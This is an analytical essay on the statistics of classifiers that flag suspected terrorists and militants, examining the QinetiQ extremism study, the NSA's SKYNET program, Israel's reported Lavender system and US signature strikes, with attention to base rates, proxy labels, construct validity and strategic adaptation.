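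Some features that sound relevant barely distinguish dangerous people from everyone else. The systematic review *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* found that the lifetime rate of mental disorder among terrorists was close to the rate in the general population. Lone attackers had higher rates than other terrorists, but their rates were still broadly in line with those expected in the general population. The evidence is limited, and the reviewers call their conclusions tentative. If they are correct, a classifier that gave much weight to psychiatric history would flag many patients and find few additional terrorists.

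The test score barely reflects this problem because people who look like attackers are a small part of the population. If 200 reporters and aid workers in a population of a million fit the pattern and the classifier flags them all, the overall false positive rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points.

### The comparison group

A classifier also needs examples of harmless people. Agencies have seldom investigated and cleared enough people to supply them, so a common shortcut is to label everyone in a random sample of the population as harmless. When one person in 10,000 is an attacker, only about one label in 10,000 is wrong, which does little damage to the classifier.

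The bigger problem is that random people differ from known attackers in many ways besides intent. If the known militants all come from one border region and the random sample comes from the whole country, a classifier can separate the two groups well just by recognizing people from the border. It will do equally well on a test set drawn from the same two groups. But if the agency uses it within the border region, it will flag many innocent residents.

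Research on terrorists has often lacked any comparison group. A trait found in 60% of attackers is no warning sign if 60% of the public has it too, because its likelihood ratio is then 1. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 members of the public about risk factors drawn from research on lone attackers and compared their answers with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists. The groups differed significantly in a number of ways, so some of these factors do help distinguish attackers from the public. The comparison suits a system that screens the general public, but an analyst choosing among people already reported for extremist remarks would need to know how common each factor is among harmless people who make such remarks.

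### The objective

The agency wants to stop future attacks, but it trains the classifier to find people who behave like the past attackers who were identified. The classifier may therefore give a low score to someone planning a new kind of attack and a high score to a harmless person who shares a past attacker's habits.

Holding back a random tenth of the cases for testing won't reveal this, because those cases come from the same period as the training cases. A fairer test would train the classifier on cases up to a certain year and test it on later ones, using only what was on record before each attack. Attackers are so rare that there may be only a handful of later cases.

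### What 97% detection meant

All four substitutions appear in a study from the British defense company QinetiQ. In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (copyright 2020–2021), Lane, Holmes and colleagues propose a system that would follow a person's online statements and alert analysts when that person seems likely to become involved in extremism or terrorism. They report that the system detected terrorism 97% of the time.

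The data were 839 quotations from 48 people, taken from Wikiquote. The speakers were Islamist and far-right terrorists and extremists, Islamic campaigners against violence, and British and EU politicians, who stood in for the general population. Three raters from a single team read each quotation without the speaker's name and called it centrist, extremist or terrorist. The combined ratings gave 681 centrist quotations, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist. A terrorist was defined as a criminal with an ideological motive who is willing to kill or harm civilians, but the raters had only the quotation to judge by.

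Software then converted each quotation into 512 numbers that represent its meaning, and a standard classifier learned to separate the terrorist quotations from the rest. The researchers divided the quotations into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every quotation once.

The 97% means that the classifier found about 27 of the 28 "terrorist" quotations. It also flagged 5% of the other 811, or about 41. So even in this collection, only about 40% of its flags matched the raters' judgments.

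The 97% figure is the share of quotations labeled terrorist that the system found, not the share of terrorists it would detect. By the researchers' count, only 24.8% of the terrorists' quotations had that label, while 53.2% were labeled extremist and 22% centrist. The figure therefore covers only about a quarter of the terrorists' quotations.

The study also included only five terrorists, along with 39 centrists and four extremists, judging by the published proportions. The centrists never made a statement with the terrorist label and the extremists almost never did, so nearly all 28 quotations with that label came from five people. Lane and colleagues do not describe keeping each speaker's quotations together when they divided the data. The classifier could therefore have trained on some of a speaker's quotations and been tested on others, and it may have done well partly by recognizing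 a speaker's usual subjects or phrasing. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) warns more generally that scores computed from the numerical representation of a text may reflect its topic, style or length.

The quotations in this collection differed in topic. The words most typical of centrist quotations mainly concerned British politics, and those most typical of terrorist quotations referred to the twin towers and other targets of attacks. The researchers sensibly included the Islamic campaigners so that the classifier would not confuse talk about Islam with extremism. But they included no similar group of reporters, historians or survivors to keep it from confusing talk about attacks with extremism.

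The 5% error rate is an average over quotations that were mostly centrist and easy to tell apart from terrorist ones. If all 41 errors fell on the 130 extremist quotations, the classifier flagged nearly a third of those. A rate near that is plausible, because a version that sorted quotations into all three classes misclassified 43% of the extremist ones as terrorist.

The researchers also tracked Osama bin Laden's statements over time. His early quotations were classified as extremist, and more terrorist ones followed after 2001, which is late for a system meant to warn of attacks.

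Unlike politicians, real users post jokes, song lyrics, fiction and news reports, often in a few words, and nobody knows what the error rate would be on such material. Suppose it stayed at 5%, and each of the million people in the earlier example, 100 of them attackers, posted one statement. The system would flag about 50,000 innocent people and perhaps 25 attackers, so roughly one flag in 2,000 would be right.

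Lane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and it shows that software can reproduce three raters' judgments of quotations fairly well. To show that the software can predict terrorism, they would need to test it on speakers who were not in its training data, using statements made before any violence and labels based on what each speaker later did.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem long before machine learning. A personality test may be designed to measure anxiety, but no direct measurement of anxiety exists to check it against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a quality a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Intent fits this definition. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct, and the paper argues that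 researchers must investigate it whenever they have no fully adequate standard to compare the test with.

The standard used to check a test is sometimes no better than the test itself. In one of their examples, a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. It's hard to see why straightening a blotter is better evidence than counting dots. The QinetiQ raters were in the same position as the psychiatrist, and so are officials who put people on a watchlist because of the same travel that a classifier measures.

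Cronbach and Meehl distrust a test that matches group labels too closely. Children's intelligence grows with age, but a test question whose answers correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect, because it would measure little besides age. By the same reasoning, if a classifier separates terrorists from politicians almost perfectly, an agency should check what other differences between the groups it might be detecting.

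Their remedy is to look for evidence that would rule out other explanations. In their example, a test's scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and with poor performance under electric shock, whereas if it measures ambition, they should correlate with career aims. The scores correlate 0.45 with the tension ratings, 0.55 with poor performance under shock, and hardly at all with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

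Coston has turned part of this approach into a statistical test for classifiers. An analyst chooses one outcome that the classifier should predict and one that it should not, recalibrates the scores separately for each, and compares the prediction errors. The classifier passes only if its errors are significantly smaller for the first outcome. Coston tried this on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The model's predictions correlated at 0.22 with first-year grades and 0.39 with race. The model passed the test for gender but not for race. Failing the test is inconclusive because the sample may be too small to show a difference.

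An agency could use the test to check whether its classifier predicts convictions for attack planning better than it predicts being a reporter or having been under surveillance. But it would need enough cases of at least one outcome that is closer to intent than the last two.

### Goodhart's law and adaptation

A signature that works today may stop working once an agency acts on it. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had been most stably related to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The usual explanation is that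 people change their behavior to suit the target. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) examines the British experience. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls his 1975 remark a throwaway line based on limited observation.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyze what happens when a statistician fits a predictive model to honest data and publishes it, and people then alter their features to get a better score. Suppose a feature has weight β in the score, and changing it by an amount a takes effort ca²/2, where c measures how hard the feature is to change. A person's net gain is βa − ca²/2, which is greatest when a = β/c. The score then shifts by β²/c. Doubling a feature's weight therefore doubles the amount by which people change it and quadruples the shift in the score. The features that best identified past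 cases are the most worth changing, unless they are hard to change.

When everyone has the same reason to manipulate their score and finds it equally hard, a statistician can correct the scores by subtracting a constant. This fails for a classifier that looks for attackers, because only the attackers have a strong reason to adapt. An attacker who learns that paying cash for a one-way ticket attracts attention will buy a return ticket with a card, while a woman who pays in cash because she has no card doesn't know about the rule and will keep paying in cash.

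The classifier has a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 99. If half of the attackers it would have caught learn to avoid the signature, its sensitivity falls to 49.5% and its likelihood ratio to 49.5. If 99% of them do, its sensitivity falls to about 1% and its likelihood ratio to about 1, so a flag carries almost no information. It still flags 9,999 innocent people in the population of a million.

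The agency could lower the threshold to catch attackers who have partly adapted, but this would flag more innocent people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for decisions such as lending. Under its assumptions about costs, if a lender becomes more accurate by making its rule harder to game, creditworthy applicants must spend more to qualify. The extra burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. The model assumes that people know the rule. Security agencies can slow adaptation by keeping a signature secret, but then innocent travelers can't avoid matching it or challenge it effectively.

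### Why rarity is a separate problem

Even if the agency knew the true intent of everyone in its training data, the same classifier would still be right about only 1% of the people it flagged in the population of a million, because attackers would be just as rare.

A bad label causes errors even when the target is common. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, which many people need. Many of these models predict the cost of a patient's future care as a stand-in for need. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated their needs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

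An agency can also make precision look better by training the classifier to predict a more common behavior. In the British Channel program, threats were far more common than attack planning. A classifier trained to find people who make threats would therefore be right more often than one trained to find planners, but most of the people it correctly flagged could still have no plan.

### When indirect evidence is good enough

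Defenders of these systems can reply that all evidence of intent is indirect. A jury can't observe what a defendant meant to do, so it infers intent from what the defendant bought, wrote and did. If using a proxy were enough to discredit a classifier, it would also discredit criminal trials.

The reply is correct about proxies in general. Cronbach and Meehl likewise deny that an inference from a pattern of correlations is "pure speculation", and they point out that a proxy can become better than the standard it was first judged by. People first accepted the thermometer because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. It then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why it worked, so people now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch.

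The strength of evidence depends on how well it rules out innocent explanations. Many harmless people buy a one-way ticket in cash, but far fewer write down a plan to attack a particular building, buy explosives and rehearse the route. Behavior should be compared with that of innocent people in the same situation, so a reporter's behavior in a war zone should be judged by how common it is among other reporters there. Evidence is also stronger when it comes from sources that don't share the same errors, such as a witness and a bank record. Preparations that an attack requires are better evidence than habits an attacker can easily change because, as Hennessy and Goodhart explain, people manipulate a measure less when doing so is harder or more expensive.

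A trial also gives the accused a chance to answer. The reporter can call her editor as a witness, and the jury can change its mind. Courts can still get intent wrong, and a prosecutor can build a case on weak proxies of intent. But a classifier that scores only travel and phone records will give the reporter the same score whatever her editor says.

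## Scoring people as suspected militants in Pakistan and Gaza

American analysts ranked Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a likely al-Qaeda courier. His name is on a June 2012 slide about SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who traveled and called like al-Qaeda's couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides. They include the system's error rates, which intelligence agencies seldom publish.

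In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to score nearly everyone in Gaza, and had bombed people because of their scores. The army denies this. Couriers were a tiny share of Pakistan's phone users, while fighters were fairly common in Gaza, so the two systems make errors for different reasons.

### The SKYNET experiment

According to the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), analysts wanted to start from "a handful of courier selectors" and find others that behaved similarly. A selector is an identifier, here a phone number paired with the subscriber number of a SIM card. The analysts had seven selectors that belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They searched about 55 million other selectors that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. A selector doesn't always correspond to one person, because one person can use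 several SIM cards and a family can share a phone.

The data were metadata, which record when and where a phone connects and whom it contacts, but not what anyone says. The analysts computed 80 features from the metadata for each identifier. One slide shows that couriers' phones connected to more different cells of the phone network than typical Pakistanis' phones did. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a companion presentation, lists other signs that interested the analysts, such as phones that only received calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips, and a round trip from Peshawar to Lahore within the past month.

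The first detector averaged the couriers' features into a typical profile, or centroid, and scored each identifier by how close it was to that profile. In early experiments, at one threshold, it missed 10% to 20% of the couriers and flagged the same share of everyone else. It did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, it flagged 20% of these phones, or 43% if it used only features of outgoing communications, compared with 50% for random guessing.

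The analysts then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree classifies a phone through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it connected to more than 30 cells in a week. The software builds each tree from a different random sample of the training cases and considers only some of the features at each question, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

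The analysts had only seven couriers, too few to set some aside for a separate test, so they used hold-one-out testing. They trained the forest on six couriers, scored the seventh, and repeated this until each courier had been left out once. They drew 100,000 identifiers at random to represent innocent people and assumed that none belonged to a courier. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, only about two of these identifiers would be mislabeled.

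The random forest flagged 0.18% of the random identifiers at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. To get more training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and extracted phone identifiers from the reports that contained it. They kept only mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these examples, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%.

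| Method | False positive rate when half of the couriers are missed | Identifiers already under surveillance among the 500 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 (expected) |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | not given |
| Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, couriers plus identifiers from reports | 0.008% | 21 |

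The added examples are weakly labeled, because a report about a courier may also contain the numbers of his brother and of the man who sold him the phone. The analysts also kept only identifiers with interesting travel, which built their own idea of a courier into the training data. It is unclear from the slides whether the cases held out for the second test were still the seven couriers or included some of the new identifiers. If they included new ones, part of the improvement came from the forest finding a travel pattern that the analysts had already selected for.

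### From 0.008% to thousands of phones

Among 55 million identifiers, a false positive rate of 0.18% means about 99,000 false flags, and a rate of 0.008% means about 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, so the table gives the precision for two guesses, assuming that the system catches half of the couriers.

| | 100 couriers | 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (99,000 false flags) | 50 true flags, precision 0.05% | 500 true flags, precision 0.5% |
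| 0.008% (4,400 false flags) | 50 true flags, precision 1.1% | 500 true flags, precision 10% |

The better version has a likelihood ratio of 6,250, about a thousand times the top of Pollanen's estimated range for the tools American courts use. Even so, Pakistan would have needed 8,800 couriers for half of the flags to be right. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, point out that a false positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. But the mail a spam filter checks is often spam, and when the filter wrongly flags a message, someone misses an email.

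The error rates are uncertain. In a sample of 100,000, a rate of 0.008% is eight phones. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0035% to 0.016%, which would mean between 1,900 and 8,700 false flags across the 55 million.

Sensitivity is far less certain, because it comes from seven couriers. No threshold can catch exactly half of seven, but if the system caught four, its true sensitivity could be from 18% to 90%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 couriers and 4,400 false flags, precision would then be between 4% and 17%. This range also assumes that the seven resembled the couriers the agency had not found, but the seven may have come from only a few groups. One slide divides their phones into "local" and "remote" communications and shows that each group's phones mostly behaved alike. A held-out courier may therefore have been easy to find because he traveled with one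 of the other six.

Another of the agency's measures, the mean reciprocal rank, can depend heavily on one courier. It is the average of 1 divided by each courier's position in the ranking. It was about 1/10 for the first random forest and 1/14 for the one with added examples, so on this measure the extra data made the system slightly worse. If one of the seven couriers ranked second and the other six were far down the list, the average would also be about 1/14.

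### Phones the agency was already watching

The slides' best evidence that SKYNET did better than chance comes from the full population of 55 million identifiers. Of the 500 that scored highest, the NSA had already "tasked" 21, or selected them for surveillance. A random draw of 500 would contain 0.64 on average, so the top 500 had 33 times as many as expected. The analysts concluded that they were on the right track.

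But a tasked phone does not necessarily belong to a courier. If the agency calculated the figure of 0.64 from all 55 million identifiers, about 70,000 identifiers were already under surveillance, far more than any plausible number of couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept (2015), the news site that published the slides, found that the visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

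The agency may also have been watching some of these phones because of the same journeys that raised their scores. In that case the 21 matches show only that the software picked out the same phones as the analysts. Some of the 21 could even be training examples, which a random forest tends to score highly because it was fitted to them. It isn't clear from the slides whether the analysts removed these before counting.

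The ranking can still be useful. The Intercept also reports that the CIA used cell phone calling patterns to track the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden's hiding place. An agency looking for another courier like him could sensibly start with the top 500 phones. The other 479 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers, truck drivers or reporters.

### Ahmad Zaidan

Zaidan had the highest score among people who had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore, though not necessarily among all 55 million. His slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera. It also shows his number in the US government's database of terrorism suspects, so the government had probably suspected him before SKYNET scored him. The analysts nevertheless presented his score as a success.

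Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son, and received several of al-Qaeda's taped messages, including a cassette of bin Laden's voice in 2002. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said that journalists have to reach out to everybody, and asked why such meetings raised no suspicion when Western reporters held them. Syria's transitional president appointed him media adviser in August 2025, according to Jordan Daily.

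Bin Laden's letters support Zaidan's account. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary, but not to get involved in how he ran the program. He also worried that someone might be monitoring journalists who came to meetings, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera". He seems to have regarded Zaidan as an outsider who was useful and possibly dangerous to meet. The NSA declined to explain why it had called Zaidan a member, and the slides contain no evidence that he was one.

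Hosni and Vulpiani observe that the classification was not utterly wrong, because Zaidan was linked to al-Qaeda, as a reporter. The features recorded his behavior but not his reason for it. Such surveillance does damage even without a missile strike, because sources may stop talking if they fear that a journalist's phone will expose them. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) made this argument when it warned of a chilling effect on reporting in Pakistan.

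In 2017 Zaidan sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET's analysis had put him on a government kill list. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in *Zaidan v. Trump* in 2018. The court assumed that he was a journalist and that he was on SKYNET's list, but found that this did not make it plausible that he was also on a kill list. He had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on SKYNET's list. The court ruled only on his standing to sue and did not decide whether SKYNET had flagged him correctly.

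His fellow plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, got further because he had narrowly survived five aerial attacks in Syria, but an appeals court dismissed his case too in January 2021 (Klehm 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). People who suspect that a secret score has endangered them can fail in court because the use of the score is also kept secret.

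### Whether scores led to strikes

SKYNET became widely known in 2016, when the website Ars Technica suggested that it might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the site that there were very few known terrorists to train the model on. He added that the NSA's assessment of the model was worthless if the agency had trained and tested it on the same records. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes this remark in cruder language. Ball later told SC Magazine that a random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

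Ball is right about the training data. His point about reusing training records for testing doesn't apply to the seven couriers, because the analysts held each one out in turn, but it may apply to the 100,000 random identifiers. The slides don't mention holding any of these out, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes a test in which the algorithm was given all of the normal patterns along with six of the seven couriers. A random forest seldom flags a phone that was labeled harmless in its training data. If the agency tested the forest on the same phones it was trained on, the actual false positive rate was higher than 0.008%, and the estimate of 4,400 false flags is too low.

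The reply to Ars Technica is about what happened after the scoring. No published document shows a SKYNET score leading directly to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says such analysis was much more likely to be one of several sources that human analysts and commanders used. The companion slides also include a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports, and the main presentation ends by saying that much remains to be done.

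The death toll is also evidence against automatic use of the scores, at least at the looser threshold. According to Popular Science, American drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, equal to about 4% of the 99,000 phones that SKYNET would have falsely flagged at that threshold. But the death toll is close to the 4,400 false flags at the stricter threshold, so the comparison alone can't show that the government never acted on a score.

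This evidence doesn't support the claim that SKYNET killed thousands of people, but there is still a narrower concern about using metadata to choose targets. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and the United States did strike people in Pakistan whose names it didn't know. Just Security warns that when an agency has rich data for finding targets but little for confirming that someone is a civilian, the score can largely determine a decision that a human formally makes.

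### Lavender, as reported and as denied

The reports from Gaza center on that worry. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. As Fortune (2024) summarizes their account, the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 according to how many of a militant's characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination. At one point the list had as many as 37,000 names, and intelligence staff knew that the system was only about 90% accurate. Fortune could not verify these claims.

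Israel's army, the IDF, replied that it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people soldiers may attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians from each strike.

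The denial fits poorly with what Israeli officers had said before the war. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the army first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, though it could not establish when or where the army used it in the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

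The army therefore probably had software that scored people as suspected militants. How officers used the scores is less certain, because those accounts depend on anonymous witnesses. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

The tool in the presentation used positive-unlabeled learning. The army has identified some people as militants and knows little about a much larger population, which includes innocent people and undiscovered militants. If the army labels only real militants, the earlier formula for a score reduces to P(L | x) = P(L | D, x) × P(D | x), where D now stands for being a militant. If the army had also found the same share c of the militants with each combination of features, it could divide the score by c to get the probability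 that a person is a militant.

In practice c varies, as the share of dangerous travelers caught did between the two air routes. An army that mostly finds militants who use certain chat groups will therefore underrate a fighter who avoids them. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". Human Rights Watch lists features from the book that could raise a person's score, such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant. Another is repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which people fleeing bombardment also do.

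### A similar error rate in two populations

According to Abraham, the 90% figure came from intelligence staff who manually checked a sample of several hundred people Lavender had picked. It is therefore an estimate of precision, and it implies that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants even by the army's definition. It can't mean that Lavender flagged 10% of innocent people. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war, and a 10% false positive rate would have flagged around 100,000 of them, far more than the list contained.

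If we assume that 40,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people belonged to armed groups, which is a guess like the numbers of couriers, we can compare the reported figures with those of the first SKYNET random forest, assuming 100 couriers.

| | SKYNET | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 55 million identifiers | 2.2 million people |
| Base rate | 1 in 550,000 | 1 in 55 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 83% |
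| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| True flags | 50 | 33,300 |
| False flags | 99,000 | 3,700 |
| Precision | 0.05% | 90% |

The two systems flag innocent people at nearly the same rate, but Lavender's flags are usually right while almost all the flags in Pakistan are wrong, mostly because the base rate is much lower there. A classifier with Lavender's error rates, applied to Pakistan's 55 million identifiers, would find 83 of the 100 couriers and produce about 94,000 false flags.

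Even with perfect labels, SKYNET would have failed as a list of couriers because couriers were so rare. Rarity explains much less in Lavender's case, where it matters more whom the army counted as a militant, how low it set the threshold, and what officers did before approving a strike.

### Definitions and thresholds

Lavender's training data included some Palestinian civil defense workers, according to Abraham's sources. These rescue workers' phones may show sudden trips to bombed buildings and calls to Hamas government officials, so a classifier trained on them will score other rescue workers highly. If the people who checked the sample used a similarly broad definition of a militant, they counted such flags as correct, and the true error rate was above 10%.

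Human Rights Watch is also concerned about how broadly Israel officially defines terrorism. In the West Bank, the Israeli army has banned Palestinian human rights organizations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to them. It isn't known whether Lavender's labels were that broad.

Officers also set the threshold. Abraham's sources said the size of the list kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defense workers. Such changes make a single error rate misleading. Suppose 97% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores are militants, but only 82% of the next 17,000 are. The whole list is then 90% correct, but nearly one in five of the people added by lowering the threshold is not a militant. An army that checks a sample of the first 20,000 and then extends the list will overestimate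 the list's accuracy.

More recent reporting suggests why a commander might want a longer list. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI supplied targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Anadolu's Turkish summary of the investigation, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını* (2026), describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to flatten buildings and bomb whatever he could.

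By the 35th day, the army had reported striking 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. That total doesn't show how large Lavender's role was, because it includes buildings, for which the army reportedly had a separate system called the Gospel. If political leaders demand a certain number of targets, officers can lower the threshold until the list is long enough. In Ben Daniel's account, the software did what its users wanted, so better accuracy would not have solved the problem.

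The law sets no agreed figure for how certain an attacker must be. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but Just Security notes that the US Defense Department's manual rejects this as a binding presumption. In September 2026, the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed Woodcock and Rehak about an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law (*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, 2026).

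### Twenty seconds for each name

A careful review could have removed many of the 3,700 innocent people from the list. One officer told Abraham that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Early in the war, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone.

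Checking that a flagged person is male is a very weak second test. Nearly all fighters pass, but so do about half of innocent people, so its likelihood ratio is about 2. If half of the 3,700 innocent people on the list were women, removing them would raise precision from 90% to about 95%. The real gain was probably smaller, because most innocent people who resemble fighters, such as policemen and rescue workers, are likely to be men.

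At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working 40 hours a week would need a little over nine weeks. That would be hard in wartime, but a large army could do it if it was prepared to strike more slowly. Analysts with more time might still defer to the score. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other information contradicts it.

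Some soldiers preferred the machine. One, quoted in the London Review of Books, said, "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism," and added that the machine "did it coldly". Software applies the same rule to everyone, while an analyst who has just lost friends may not. Whether that makes the software safer depends on how often analysts choose the wrong person without a score, and there is no public figure for this. If the rule wrongly flags rescue workers, applying it consistently does not protect them.

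Errors can also enter after the review. According to Abraham, a tool called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function and cautioned that people in war zones often change phones or numbers. If 90% of the people on the list are militants, the tracked phone is with the right person 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, only 81% of strikes will be aimed at a militant who is there.

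Even when a flag is correct, a strike on the target's home can kill many innocent people. If 90% of the people on a list were militants, and every strike killed the listed person and two relatives who were not militants, only 30% of the dead would be militants. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the bombing had wiped out entire families in their houses. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

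## Drone strikes on unidentified people who fit a pattern

In a signature strike, an armed force attacks people because they behave like terrorists or fighters, without knowing their names. A personality strike targets a known individual. Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, says that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks up to that time.

The Lavender system in Gaza gave officers names to approve, whereas a signature strike targets people whose names are unknown, often without a computed score. People watching live video act as the classifier by comparing what they see with a pattern, and each false positive may result in a death.

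### From Pakistan to Yemen

In early 2008, the Bush administration stopped requiring drone operators in Pakistan to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before attacking. They could now strike a convoy that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians low. That summer the administration loosened the rule again. "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it," an official recalled, according to Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*.

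President Obama inherited the practice and at first didn't realize that the strikes he authorized included attacks on unidentified people. When the CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see many men of military age but didn't necessarily know who they were, Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." But he let the strikes continue, and in April 2012 he allowed them in Yemen too. The CIA meanwhile renamed them "terrorist attack disruption strikes".

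In May 2013 Obama announced stricter rules for strikes outside declared war zones. Officials had to be nearly certain who the target was and that no civilians would die. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat, and capture had to be infeasible. Taken literally, the identity requirement ruled out signature strikes, but a strike in Pakistan in January 2015 hit people the government had not identified. The first Trump administration relaxed the rules in 2017, and the Biden administration tightened them in 2022. Since September 2025 the United States has again been killing people, now on boats, without identifying all of them.

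### What counts as a signature

The Obama administration never published its signatures. *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen*, from ProPublica, collected descriptions that current and former officials, most of them anonymous, had given to reporters. The table sorts the main signatures by what they would show about a person if the observation were correct.

| What it would show | Reported signatures |
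|---|---|
| Preparation for an attack | Assembling a car bomb; possessing explosives; fitting out a truck to attack the US embassy in Yemen |
| Possible preparation | Armed men training, or boarding pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border |
| Association | Entering or leaving a known al-Qaeda compound; consorting with known militants; traveling in a convoy that resembles a leader's |
| Presence | Being in a large group of armed men; being a man between 20 and 40 |

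The definition based on age and sex came from Cameron Munter, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, and he may have been exaggerating. Officials also joked that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp.

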